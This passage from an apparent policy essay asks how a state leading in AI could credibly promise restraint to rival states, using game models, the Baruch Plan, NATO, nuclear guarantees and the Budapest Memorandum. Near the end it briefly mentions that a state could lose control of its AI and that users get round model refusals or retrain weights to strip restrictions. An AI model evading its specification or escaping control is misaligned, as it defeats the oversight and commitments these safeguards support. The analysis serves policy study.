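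### Would anyone impose the penalty?

The model treats the penalty as certain. Suppose instead that breaking the promise carries a 30% chance of a penalty of 100. A leader that cares only about the average outcome would see an expected penalty of 30, which is less than the 50 it gains from domination, so it would break the promise. To match that gain, the chance would have to rise to 50%, or the penalty to about 167.

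The penalty for breaking a public promise would have to come from voters or foreign governments. There is some evidence that voters care. In a survey experiment, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (*Backing Out or Backing In*, 2015) found that a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it loses public support. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it.

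Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by later refusing trade or cooperation. A leader with an overwhelming advantage might not need either, so the chance of punishment falls as the leader's power grows, and is lowest when the laggard most needs it. Patell and Guest think the leader would still have some reason to keep its promise, since it might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling the world as a tyrant, but they don't expect this to be enough on its own.

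The arithmetic changes for smaller betrayals, such as inspectors passing the laggard's chip designs to the leader's companies. If the leader would gain only 5, a 30% chance of losing 100 is an expected penalty of 30, much more than enough to deter it. But the theft might never be discovered. If the chance of punishment were 3%, the expected penalty would be only 3, and the promise would again be hard to believe. Better detection would probably do more to make this kind of promise credible than heavier penalties would.

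### How much doubt can the laggard accept?

The laggard may choose to wait even if it isn't certain that the leader will show restraint. If it thinks the leader will exploit its advantage with probability q, it expects to lose 100q by waiting and 10 by attacking. It therefore waits as long as q is at most 10%, or in general at most c/V_B.

This threshold depends heavily on how much the laggard would lose by attacking. If it would lose 50 in a war, it would wait until the risk reached 50%. If it could cripple the leader's project by sabotage and lose only 2, it would tolerate a risk of only 2%. Nuclear weapons on both sides should therefore make a laggard wait longer before starting an open war, but they may do little to discourage quieter attacks that it expects to keep limited.

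A laggard deciding whether to join an inspection regime faces a similar calculation, except that its alternative is to stay out. Suppose joining would gain it 5 if the leader behaved and lose it 40 if the leader misused what the inspectors found. It should join only if it thinks the chance of misuse is at most 5/45, or about 11%. If the gain from joining were larger, the laggard could accept a higher chance of misuse.

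### Larger gains and different leaders

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that AI makes worse, the first of which they call the *power shift problem*. The leader would make its promise now but have to keep it after becoming far more powerful, so its current incentives and past behaviour might be poor guides to what it would do. Suppose it agreed to forfeit a sum equal to 5% of its current national income if it broke its promise, and AI then made its economy ten times larger. The penalty would shrink to 0.5% of national income, while the gain from domination might grow. A good record is also less reassuring, because the leader built it while other states could still resist.

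The *type shift problem* is that the people in charge change, and so do their aims. A restrained president may have an aggressive successor, or may come to enjoy power. In an appendix, Patell and Guest try to show how much this weakens a promise of restraint. They assume that a restrained leader has a probability p of turning aggressive before the last move. The laggard then loses 100p on average by waiting, and they conclude that it attacks if p is above 10%, even if the leader has tied its hands.

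That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because it conflicts with the paper's result about tying hands. The penalty worked because it was at least as large as an *aggressive* leader's gain. If the gain is 50 and the penalty is a guaranteed 60, a leader that turned aggressive would lose 10 by exploiting its advantage, so it would still hold back. The laggard could safely wait even if p were 100%. A change of aims matters only if the new leader would gain more than 60 from domination or could cancel the penalty.

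The laggard has to estimate the chance that some future leader will gain more from domination than it would lose from the penalty. Suppose the laggard sees an 8% chance of a leader who would gain 80. A penalty of 60 would not stop that leader, but the laggard waits because the risk is below the 10% threshold for attacking. If the chance is 15%, it attacks unless the penalty rises to at least 80. The current leader would have to choose a penalty large enough to restrain its most ambitious plausible successor, and a government that considers itself harmless may be reluctant to do that.

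Changes of leadership weaken reassurance far more when it rests on character. The laggard can infer little about the next administration from a president's record of moderation or appointment of cautious generals. Regular diplomacy can at least provide newer evidence, but Patell and Guest warn that the leading side may discover too late that the laggard never believed its assurances.

### Why threats undermine promises

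A guarantor also has to threaten members who cheat, and must assure them that they won't be punished if they comply. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the study of nuclear strategy, pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that scholars have neglected these assurances, and that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a strong state can easily come back with further demands.

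The difficulty of believing a stronger side's promise of restraint may help explain why the United States often fails to get its way by threats despite its military strength. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told United Nations weapons inspectors that his country had no guarantee against another attack whether or not it complied. Before Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he received assurances that Washington would not seek to overthrow him, but the United States intervened against his regime in 2011. These cases are suggestive, but they differed in many other ways.

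In an experiment in March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan, promised peaceful relations, and threatened to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

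They then asked how likely China was to contest the American military presence if its demand was refused, how likely it was to do so even if the demand was met, and how firmly the United States should resist. The answers to the first two questions were on five-point scales:

- Chinese superiority made China's assurance less believable by about 0.2 points, and its threat more believable by about 0.45.
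- A kept deal with Vietnam made the assurance more believable by about 0.35 points, with no clear effect on the threat.
- The kept deal made respondents about 13% less willing to resist China's demand. Chinese superiority also made them less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance.

The researchers assigned the facts at random, so this is good evidence that both power and past restraint affected what these respondents believed. But the effects are small. Superiority on its own accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how far people believed the assurance, and China's record accounted for about 2%. Ordinary citizens also may not reason like governments, although the results were similar among respondents who more closely resembled policymakers.

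The experiment is mildly encouraging for a leader with a modest lead, since a single kept agreement more than offset the effect of greater power. It is much weaker evidence about a decisive advantage, because respondents were judging a stronger regional navy, not a state that nobody could resist. Cebul and colleagues note that a reputation can solve a commitment problem only if losing it would hurt the state enough to make betrayal unattractive, which is the tying-hands condition again, with the loss of reputation as the penalty.

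In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book on coercion, the political scientist Reid Pauly describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps that make a threat more severe and believable weaken the promise not to carry it out if the target complies. A target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Pauly has also applied the idea to the Iranian nuclear negotiations, according to the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024).

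A leader that guaranteed an AI regime would face this dilemma if, for example, it developed cyberweapons to disable the data centres of cheats, since it could also use them on a laggard that had kept the rules. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, a record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, which suggests a partial way out. But a leader can only build such a record by passing up chances to exploit others, and the laggard has to decide whether to cooperate before it has seen the leader do this many times.

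### Could partial reassurance be enough?

Patell and Guest reply that rivals probably don't face the worst case pessimists describe. A rival may doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain it first, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. Each doubt lowers the danger the rival expects from waiting.

Suppose a laggard thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the leader will get it if it is, and a 60% chance that the leader would then exploit it. The overall risk is 15%, and the laggard attacks if the risk is above 10%. If the leader can lower the laggard's estimate of the chance of exploitation from 60% to 40%, the overall risk falls to 10% and the laggard waits, so the leader doesn't have to prove that it is harmless. The laggard may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the leader's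 restraint only has to last until then.

This is a good argument for making the effort, and it fits the present uncertainty about what AI can do, but it is a weaker basis for a lasting guarantee. If the leader's AI kept improving, the laggard might come to believe that a decisive advantage was both possible and close. If the first two figures were each 90%, a 40% chance of exploitation would mean an overall risk of about 32%. The leader would then need to cut that 40% to roughly 12%, perhaps within months. Partial reassurance gives the two sides time, and its value depends on whether they use that time to set up something stronger.

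Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, would rather prevent anyone from gaining such an advantage. They argue that the case for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, defeats itself. If the first state to build superintelligence would dominate all others, its rivals would have good reason to attack before it finished. It could avoid this only if its rivals were unaware of the danger, if it kept its project secret, or if they were close enough behind to hope to win. But if rivals were unaware of the danger, there would be no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely for such a large project, and a close contest would leave no time for safety work.

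Even a state that escaped attack could lose control of its AI. If it kept control, the few people in charge might gain enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman add that American advocates of a race have given China and Russia reason to worry. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A rival may find such a statement more believable than a promise of restraint, because the speaker has less apparent reason to make it up.

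They conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. Their illustration gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to list these last two payoffs in reverse, since their text describes the game this way.)

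With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that the other will. But this threshold depends on the low value Katzke and Futerman give to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better by racing even if it were certain of the other's restraint. They justify the low value by the dangers of racing and by assuming that states mainly want to survive. That assumption excludes the aggressive leader, who causes the difficulty in Patell and Guest's game.

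Much still depends on reassurance in another of their examples. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would change its decision only if it believed that the agreement lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%.

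Still, a promise not to build superintelligence has one clear advantage over a promise not to exploit it, because the laggard might find out about a violation while it could still respond. A leader that already had a decisive advantage could break its promise when nobody could stop it. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which looks optimistic. As Patell and Guest note, several American companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks. The same companies sell AI to the public, so inspectors would have to look for a forbidden project inside an ordinary business.

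## How did American guarantees work after 1945?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if the world accepted international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. American promises to Western Europe and Japan have lasted for decades, but the assurances Ukraine received in 1994 did not prevent Russia from invading twice.

### 1946: who disarms first?

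The offer began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so in March 1946 they proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single state would end up with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

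The financier Bernard Baruch then turned the proposal into official policy. His main change was to add punishments. Acheson's group had left these out to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

On paper, the result had all three parts of a guarantee. Swift punishment of cheats would protect those who complied, the United States would restrain itself by scrapping its bombs, and the authority would supply knowledge and materials for peaceful uses. But Baruch attached a condition in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after all states had agreed on "an adequate system for control", put it into operation and set up punishments. Although the United States was the strongest state in the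 world, he also wanted a guarantee for it before it disarmed. He said a country about to give up its "winning weapons" needed "a guarantee of safety", perhaps even against war itself.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that took the steps in the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An authority takes control, starting with a survey of uranium and thorium | States ban the making, keeping and use of atomic weapons |
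| End of American bombs | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Inspection | Part of the authority's routine work, with free access | A committee would study it |
| Punishment | Immediate, with no veto | Under national laws, with the Security Council veto kept |
| Who is exposed first | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, recognised that his own government's proposed sequence of steps put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped after the early stages and kept both the survey results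 and its bombs. A laggard in AI that opened its data centres before the leader had given up anything would be in the Soviet Union's position.

Gromyko's proposed sequence was just as unattractive to Washington. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Under his plan, it would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, in return for a signed agreement and a promise that each country would punish its own violators. Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step. This was the commitment problem again, because each side feared what the other would do after the first stage.

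In public, Baruch and Gromyko argued mostly about the veto. Baruch insisted that no great power should be able to block punishment. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reports Gromyko as saying that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances". Wallace and others thought the quarrel pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, and the only serious punishment would be war, with or without a vote.

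A fairer sequence probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Papers from Stalin's files, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Moscow shifted on inspection. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the country appeared to oppose any inspection, and in November Stalin approved a call for inspection bodies. In June 1947 the Soviet Union formally proposed inspectors with access to mines and plants, though any punishment would still have gone through the Security Council. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he never slowed it. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either.

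American support was also thin. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like Moscow, was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. Most officials expected the monopoly to last much longer, so they saw little reason to make concessions for an agreement. At the end of 1946 the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

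The American and Soviet governments could not agree on a text because of their dispute over sequence, and neither wanted an agreement enough to look hard for a better text. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have changed the result, partly because Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to his state's survival.

### Why did Western Europe accept American leadership?

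A state that wins a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that they will support. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that the United States chose to build an order after 1945, and that to succeed it had to reassure weaker states that it would neither dominate nor abandon them. It therefore bound itself and them to institutions such as NATO and the postwar bodies for trade and finance, which gave allies rules to appeal to and a voice in decisions. In return, the weaker states accepted an order that suited the United States and would be hard to leave.

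Ikenberry writes that such institutions "limit the returns to power". Like a domestic constitution, they keep the stronger side from taking everything, so the weaker side can accept losing.

A made-up example shows why both sides might agree to rules. Suppose a leader and its partners could share benefits of 100 a year, but without rules they lose a fifth of that to quarrels. For ten years the leader is strong enough to take 70% of the remaining 80, which is 56, and the partners get 24. The leader then declines, and for the next 20 years it gets 24 and the partners get 56. Over the 30 years the leader gets 1,040 and the partners get 1,360. If they instead agree at the start on rules that split the full 100 equally, each side gets 1,500. The leader gives up 6 a year while it is strong and gains 26 a year afterwards.

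This only works if members would lose a lot by leaving the arrangement. Otherwise the leader could gain 6 a year by breaking the rules in the first decade, and the partners could do the same later. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making arrangements that are hard to leave, because their institutions are "stickier". The example also depends on the leader expecting to decline. If it expected to take 56 every year for ever, it would have no reason to accept 50. A leader in AI that expected its advantage to keep growing would therefore have much less reason to bind itself than the United States had in 1945.

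The Marshall Plan was the supply part of the American guarantee. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, mostly as grants, and gave the recipients a say in how they used the money by asking them to draw up a joint recovery programme. The United States also invited the Soviet Union, but Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, walked out of the talks in Paris in July 1947. He objected that a joint programme would have required each country to disclose its resources and economic plans to the others. The Soviet Union treated such disclosure, which America's allies accepted, as interference, just as it had treated the survey of its uranium.

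NATO supplied the protection. Twelve countries signed its treaty in April 1949. Article 5 commits each member to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but requires it to take only "such action as it deems necessary". Taken literally, this wording does not oblige any member to fight, so it left the American Congress its power to declare war.

The United States made up for the loose wording by stationing soldiers in Europe. After the Korean War began in 1950, it sent four more divisions and put an American general in command of the alliance's forces, and by the mid-1950s it had more than 400,000 military personnel there. Schelling explained that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not defeat a Soviet attack, but its soldiers could die in one, and no president could then easily stay out of the war.

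Reiter and Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), doubt that a small force is enough, because an attacker may expect to win quickly and present the guarantor with a finished conquest. They argue that the force has to be large enough to affect the battle. Western Europe had such a force as well as a garrison in Berlin. But troops support only one part of a guarantee. They made the American promise to defend West Germany more credible, but did nothing to stop the United States from putting pressure on West Germany itself.

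Glaser (2019) argues that the Soviet threat explains most of this without institutions. States tend to ally against whoever threatens them most, and after 1945 the Soviet Union was the greatest threat to both Western Europe and the United States. The United States kept its promise because it did not want the Soviet Union to control Europe, and its allies trusted that promise for the same reason. Glaser also denies that institutions can bind a strong state when the stakes are high enough. Schweller (2001) raised a similar doubt earlier, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, about whether bodies such as NATO really limit the leading state's power.

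The Suez crisis of 1956 is good evidence for the critics. When Britain and France attacked Egypt, the United States refused to support the pound until they agreed to withdraw. Both were founding members of NATO, but neither the treaty nor their voice in the alliance protected them from this pressure. However, the United States used financial pressure rather than force, and NATO survived.

The end of the Cold War was a better test of whether the Soviet threat had held NATO together. If it had, the alliance should have weakened once the threat was gone, and many scholars expected it to. Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, replies that they had overlooked how far the members had bound themselves to each other. NATO survived, and it took in new members from 1999. But keeping the alliance going was easy in those years. The United States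 withdrew about two-thirds of its troops from Europe, European governments cut their armies, and for two decades nobody threatened to invade a member. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out throughout the Cold War, joined only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The threat seems to explain why the guarantee began and why states still want it, and the institutions help explain why it lasted in between.

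Ikenberry's one claim about a rival is that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990 partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would take advantage of them. This would be an important case of restraint reassuring an opponent, but Soviet leaders also had other reasons to accept. Their economy was failing, and West Germany agreed to pay the Soviet Union at least 12 billion marks and to limit the size of its own army.

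Unwritten promises also proved open to dispute. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would move "not one inch" to the east. No treaty recorded this, and historians still dispute whether it covered countries beyond East Germany or amounted to a promise at all. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Russian leaders have called that a betrayal ever since, and American officials have replied that they broke no commitment. A written agreement would have settled what the United States had agreed to, though it would not have forced the country to comply.

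### How did the nuclear umbrella keep allies from building bombs?

A nuclear umbrella is a promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary. The promise is hard to believe because keeping it could lead to the destruction of the guarantor's own cities. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. France built its own arsenal without waiting for a satisfactory answer.

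Most other allies did not. In 1963 Kennedy worried that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is one reason. Its main terms are:

- The five states that had tested a bomb by 1967 may keep their weapons but may not help others to get them.
- All other members give up nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material.
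- Everyone may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can help others to do so should.
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty settled the 1946 dispute over who should give up the bomb first in favour of the states that had it. States without nuclear weapons renounced them at once, while those with them promised to negotiate disarmament later, with no deadline. Many governments still thought this worthwhile because the treaty also bound their neighbours. The treaty doesn't promise protection. In a separate declaration in 1968, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union said they would seek help through the Security Council for any member under nuclear attack, but each of them could veto that help. India found the offer inadequate and did not join the treaty.

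The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty together. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They got that far by trading concessions over West Germany, the country Moscow least wanted to have nuclear weapons. The United States dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet that several NATO members would have run jointly, and the Soviet Union accepted that American bombs would stay in Europe under American control. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) describes the result as collusion between the two strongest states to keep others from acquiring nuclear weapons. Neither had to trust the other's restraint, because each had its own reasons to keep bombs away from its allies and the means to put pressure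 on them.

The American umbrella may have persuaded those allies to stay non-nuclear. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) compared states with and without a guarantee from a nuclear power and found that those with one were significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. But reassurance may not explain the difference, since a guarantor may prefer to protect countries that were unlikely to build a bomb anyway, and may punish those that try. The statistics cannot easily distinguish allies that felt safe from those that feared losing their protector.

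Archival research suggests that fear of losing American protection mattered a good deal. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), argues that American officials made West Germany's protection depend on its not acquiring nuclear weapons. West Germany relied on American troops, so it could not dismiss the threat to withdraw them, and it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

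The United States helped to stop South Korea's nuclear weapons programme by threatening to end a guarantee that South Korea already doubted. Richard Nixon had weakened the guarantee in 1971 by withdrawing one of the two American divisions there, about 20,000 soldiers, over President Park Chung-hee's objections. Doubt about the guarantee encouraged Park to start the programme in secret. When American officials discovered it, they warned him that the whole relationship was at risk, and in January 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have extracted plutonium.

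A guarantor therefore has leverage over an ally that values its guarantee. A threat to leave works only if the ally believes the guarantor would otherwise stay. If the United States had withdrawn both divisions, Park would have had little left to lose. A guarantor that often threatens to leave also leads its allies to prepare for its departure. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, about three-quarters of South Koreans supported building their own nuclear weapons.

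The same method would be harder to use on a rival. The United States could threaten to withdraw the protection that West Germany depended on. With China, it would have to threaten to withhold something else, such as chips, because China does not depend on American protection.

### What did Ukraine receive in 1994?

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. They made up the third-largest arsenal in the world, but Moscow kept the means to launch them. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return it received fuel for its power stations, American money for dismantling missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum, which the United States, Britain, Russia and Ukraine signed on 5 December 1994.

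The other three signatories promised Ukraine that they would:

- respect its independence and existing borders;
- not use or threaten force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
- not use economic pressure to make it give up its sovereign rights;
- ask the Security Council to help if it became a victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them together with a nuclear-armed state;
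- consult if a question arose about these commitments.

The promises to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum are almost entirely promises of restraint. None of the other signatories promised to defend Ukraine. They must seek help for it from the UN Security Council only if it faces an attack or a threat involving nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto that help. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking a promise and gives nobody the job of judging whether a signatory has done so. The English version uses the word "assurances" because American negotiators reserved "guarantee" for commitments like those to NATO allies. The Ukrainian and Russian versions use a word that means "guarantees".

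In February 2014 Russian troops seized Crimea. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum provides for, and the American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. Ten days later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. Lavrov later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which the text contradicts. Russia invaded the rest of the country on 24 February 2022 and vetoed another resolution the next day.

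When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, the United States kept its promises under the Budapest Memorandum, but it had promised little. After the 2022 invasion it did much more than the memorandum required, sending Ukraine about $66 billion in military aid by January 2025. But that aid depended on what each administration wanted. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week to put pressure on Kyiv, and the memorandum did not prohibit this.

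The memorandum achieved Washington's aim, since the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996, but it did not protect Ukraine from Russia. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because no promise would restrain Russia. He was right about Russia, but Ukraine may not have been able to follow his advice. It would have had to take control of the warheads and replace them as they aged, with little money and no Western aid, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine finished.

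Russia, the stronger neighbour, promised Ukraine restraint in exchange for something Ukraine could not take back, with no penalty if Russia broke the promise.

### How often do allies keep their word in war?

*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared allies' decisions with the wording of their treaties and found that allies kept their promises in about 75% of the wars that tested them between 1816 and 1944. An earlier count put the figure at 27%, but it treated allies as unreliable if they stayed out of a war that their treaty did not require them to join.

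Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), extended the period to 2003 with updated data and found a much lower figure, 50%. Most of the fall comes from the years after 1945, when allies kept their promises only 22% of the time, compared with 66% before. Over the whole period, allies honoured defence pacts 41% of the time.

Attackers do not choose their targets at random, so the low figure since 1945 does not mean that four out of five alliances are worthless. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are reliable and 20 are not, and that attackers can usually tell which are which. They attack two countries with reliable allies, by mistake, and ten with unreliable ones. Allies then keep their promises in two wars out of 12, or 17%, although 80% of the alliances are reliable. The strongest American guarantees largely went untested, since nobody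 invaded West Germany or, after 1953, South Korea. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, on behalf of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

These counts of wartime betrayals also miss promises that a government withdraws before anyone can test them. In December 1978 the United States announced that it would recognise Beijing and end its defence treaty with Taiwan, giving the year's notice that the treaty required. The counts leave out private promises too, such as Nixon's assurance to the president of South Vietnam in January 1973 that the United States would respond "with full force" if the North broke the peace agreement. Congress banned further American combat in Indochina that summer, Nixon resigned a year later, and the South fell in April 1975.

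In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds also studied which states break their promises. States did so more often when their power or political system had changed since they signed. Great powers broke their promises more often than small ones, and democracies less often than other states. These findings fit the two difficulties that Patell and Guest describe, that power shifts and that the people in charge change. They suggest that a guarantee is less likely to be kept if a great power gives it just before a large change in its own strength.

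### How do allies rate the United States now?

America's allies have become openly doubtful of its guarantees since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. On the night he won the German election that February, Friedrich Merz said his priority was to strengthen Europe until it achieved "independence" from the United States. In a survey published in April by the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, 77% of respondents doubted that the United States would protect Japan in a military crisis, and 15% thought it would.

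Official commitments did not change. On his way to the NATO summit in June 2025, Trump said that whether he was committed to Article 5 "depends on your definition". He and the other leaders then issued a declaration calling their commitment to it "ironclad". The allies also agreed to raise their spending on defence and security to 5% of national income by 2035, which could strengthen the alliance but also prepares Europe to manage without the United States.

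The dispute over Greenland did more damage because it made allies fear domination as well as abandonment. In December 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service warned that the United States no longer ruled out using military force, even against allies. The next month Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his claim to the island, which belongs to Denmark. He dropped the threat within days and said he would not use force. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum that the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition". In a poll taken two months earlier by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, only 16% of people in the EU countries covered regarded the United States as an ally, while 20% called it a rival or an enemy.

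Polls like these measure mood as well as expectations, and a government may complain about a guarantee it still relies on. No European ally has left NATO or asked American troops to go. But the doubts now extend to AI, because Washington interrupted the British testing institute's access to new American models in September 2026.

### What rivals relied on instead

The American guarantees that lasted were made to allies. They rested on a shared enemy, on American troops stationed among the people they protected, and on institutions that gave the allies a say. None of these carries over easily to a rival. The Soviet Union was the shared enemy, and American soldiers stationed there would have looked like an occupation, however strongly their presence bound Washington to its promises.

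The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes cooperated without guaranteeing each other anything. They set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty because both wanted fewer nuclear states, and limited their missiles in 1972, after satellites let each count the other's launchers. Each also kept enough weapons to retaliate if the other cheated.

That last condition may be missing in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little, so a rival with somewhat fewer can still feel safe. They don't see the strategic value of AI leveling off in the same way, and they expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear tests and missiles. A rival's nuclear weapons may still secure its survival, as Fearon argues, but they would not secure its supply of chips and models.

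This small record cannot show that a rival would always refuse an American guarantee. The United States gave its strongest commitments to countries it already wanted to defend, and it never made a comparable effort to reassure an opponent. Baruch's offer came closest, but it would have let the United States keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had revealed what it had.

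## What could the leader do to bind itself?

A leader that wants to bind itself can accept a penalty larger than what it would gain by breaking its promise of restraint, or it can try to make breaking the promise impossible. Patell and Guest call the second approach a *foreclosure guarantee*. They describe devices of both kinds that the United States could adopt, from new laws to weapons that cannot fire first. A laggard would want to know what it could check for itself, how the leader might evade the device, and whether the device exists yet.

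### Instructions for AI models

AI developers write model specifications, or constitutions, that set out how they want a model to behave, and then train the model to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding to these documents a duty to respect other states' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A model that obeyed this rule would refuse to help plan an attack on another country's nuclear forces.

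A rival could read a published specification but could not tell from it whether the armed forces used a different model. Training also does not always produce the intended behaviour, and users keep finding ways round a model's refusals. The leader has an easier method. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing. The rival would therefore have to check each model in use and keep checking that nobody had altered it.

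The government could at least make such changes awkward. Patell and Guest propose a public procedure for amending the specification, audits whenever someone removes a restriction, and tight limits on who may use the unrestricted version. A determined president could still order a change, but more people would know about it. Specifications already exist, but nobody knows how to make a model follow one without fail.

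### Congress and secret weapons

A 1973 law requires an American president who uses force without congressional approval to report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Presidents have avoided this limit by reading it narrowly. The Obama administration argued that bombing Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and in 2018 the Trump administration held that air strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The second Trump administration took a similar view of its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

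Congress could require a president to consult it, or even get its consent, before a first strike, by which Patell and Guest mean an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week or were expected by the president to do so. An AI-run cyberattack that disabled a rival's missiles in one afternoon might involve no soldiers, so under that bill the president could launch it without consulting Congress. Congress did not pass that bill, or broader ones introduced in 2021 and 2023.

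The rules on covert action have similar gaps. A president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight congressional leaders. The president may also say nothing beforehand and report later "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning the White House and Congress have disputed. Patell and Guest would replace that phrase with a deadline. They would also stop the Pentagon from placing weapons developed with AI in its most secretive category of weapons programme, about which it briefs only four people from each relevant committee.

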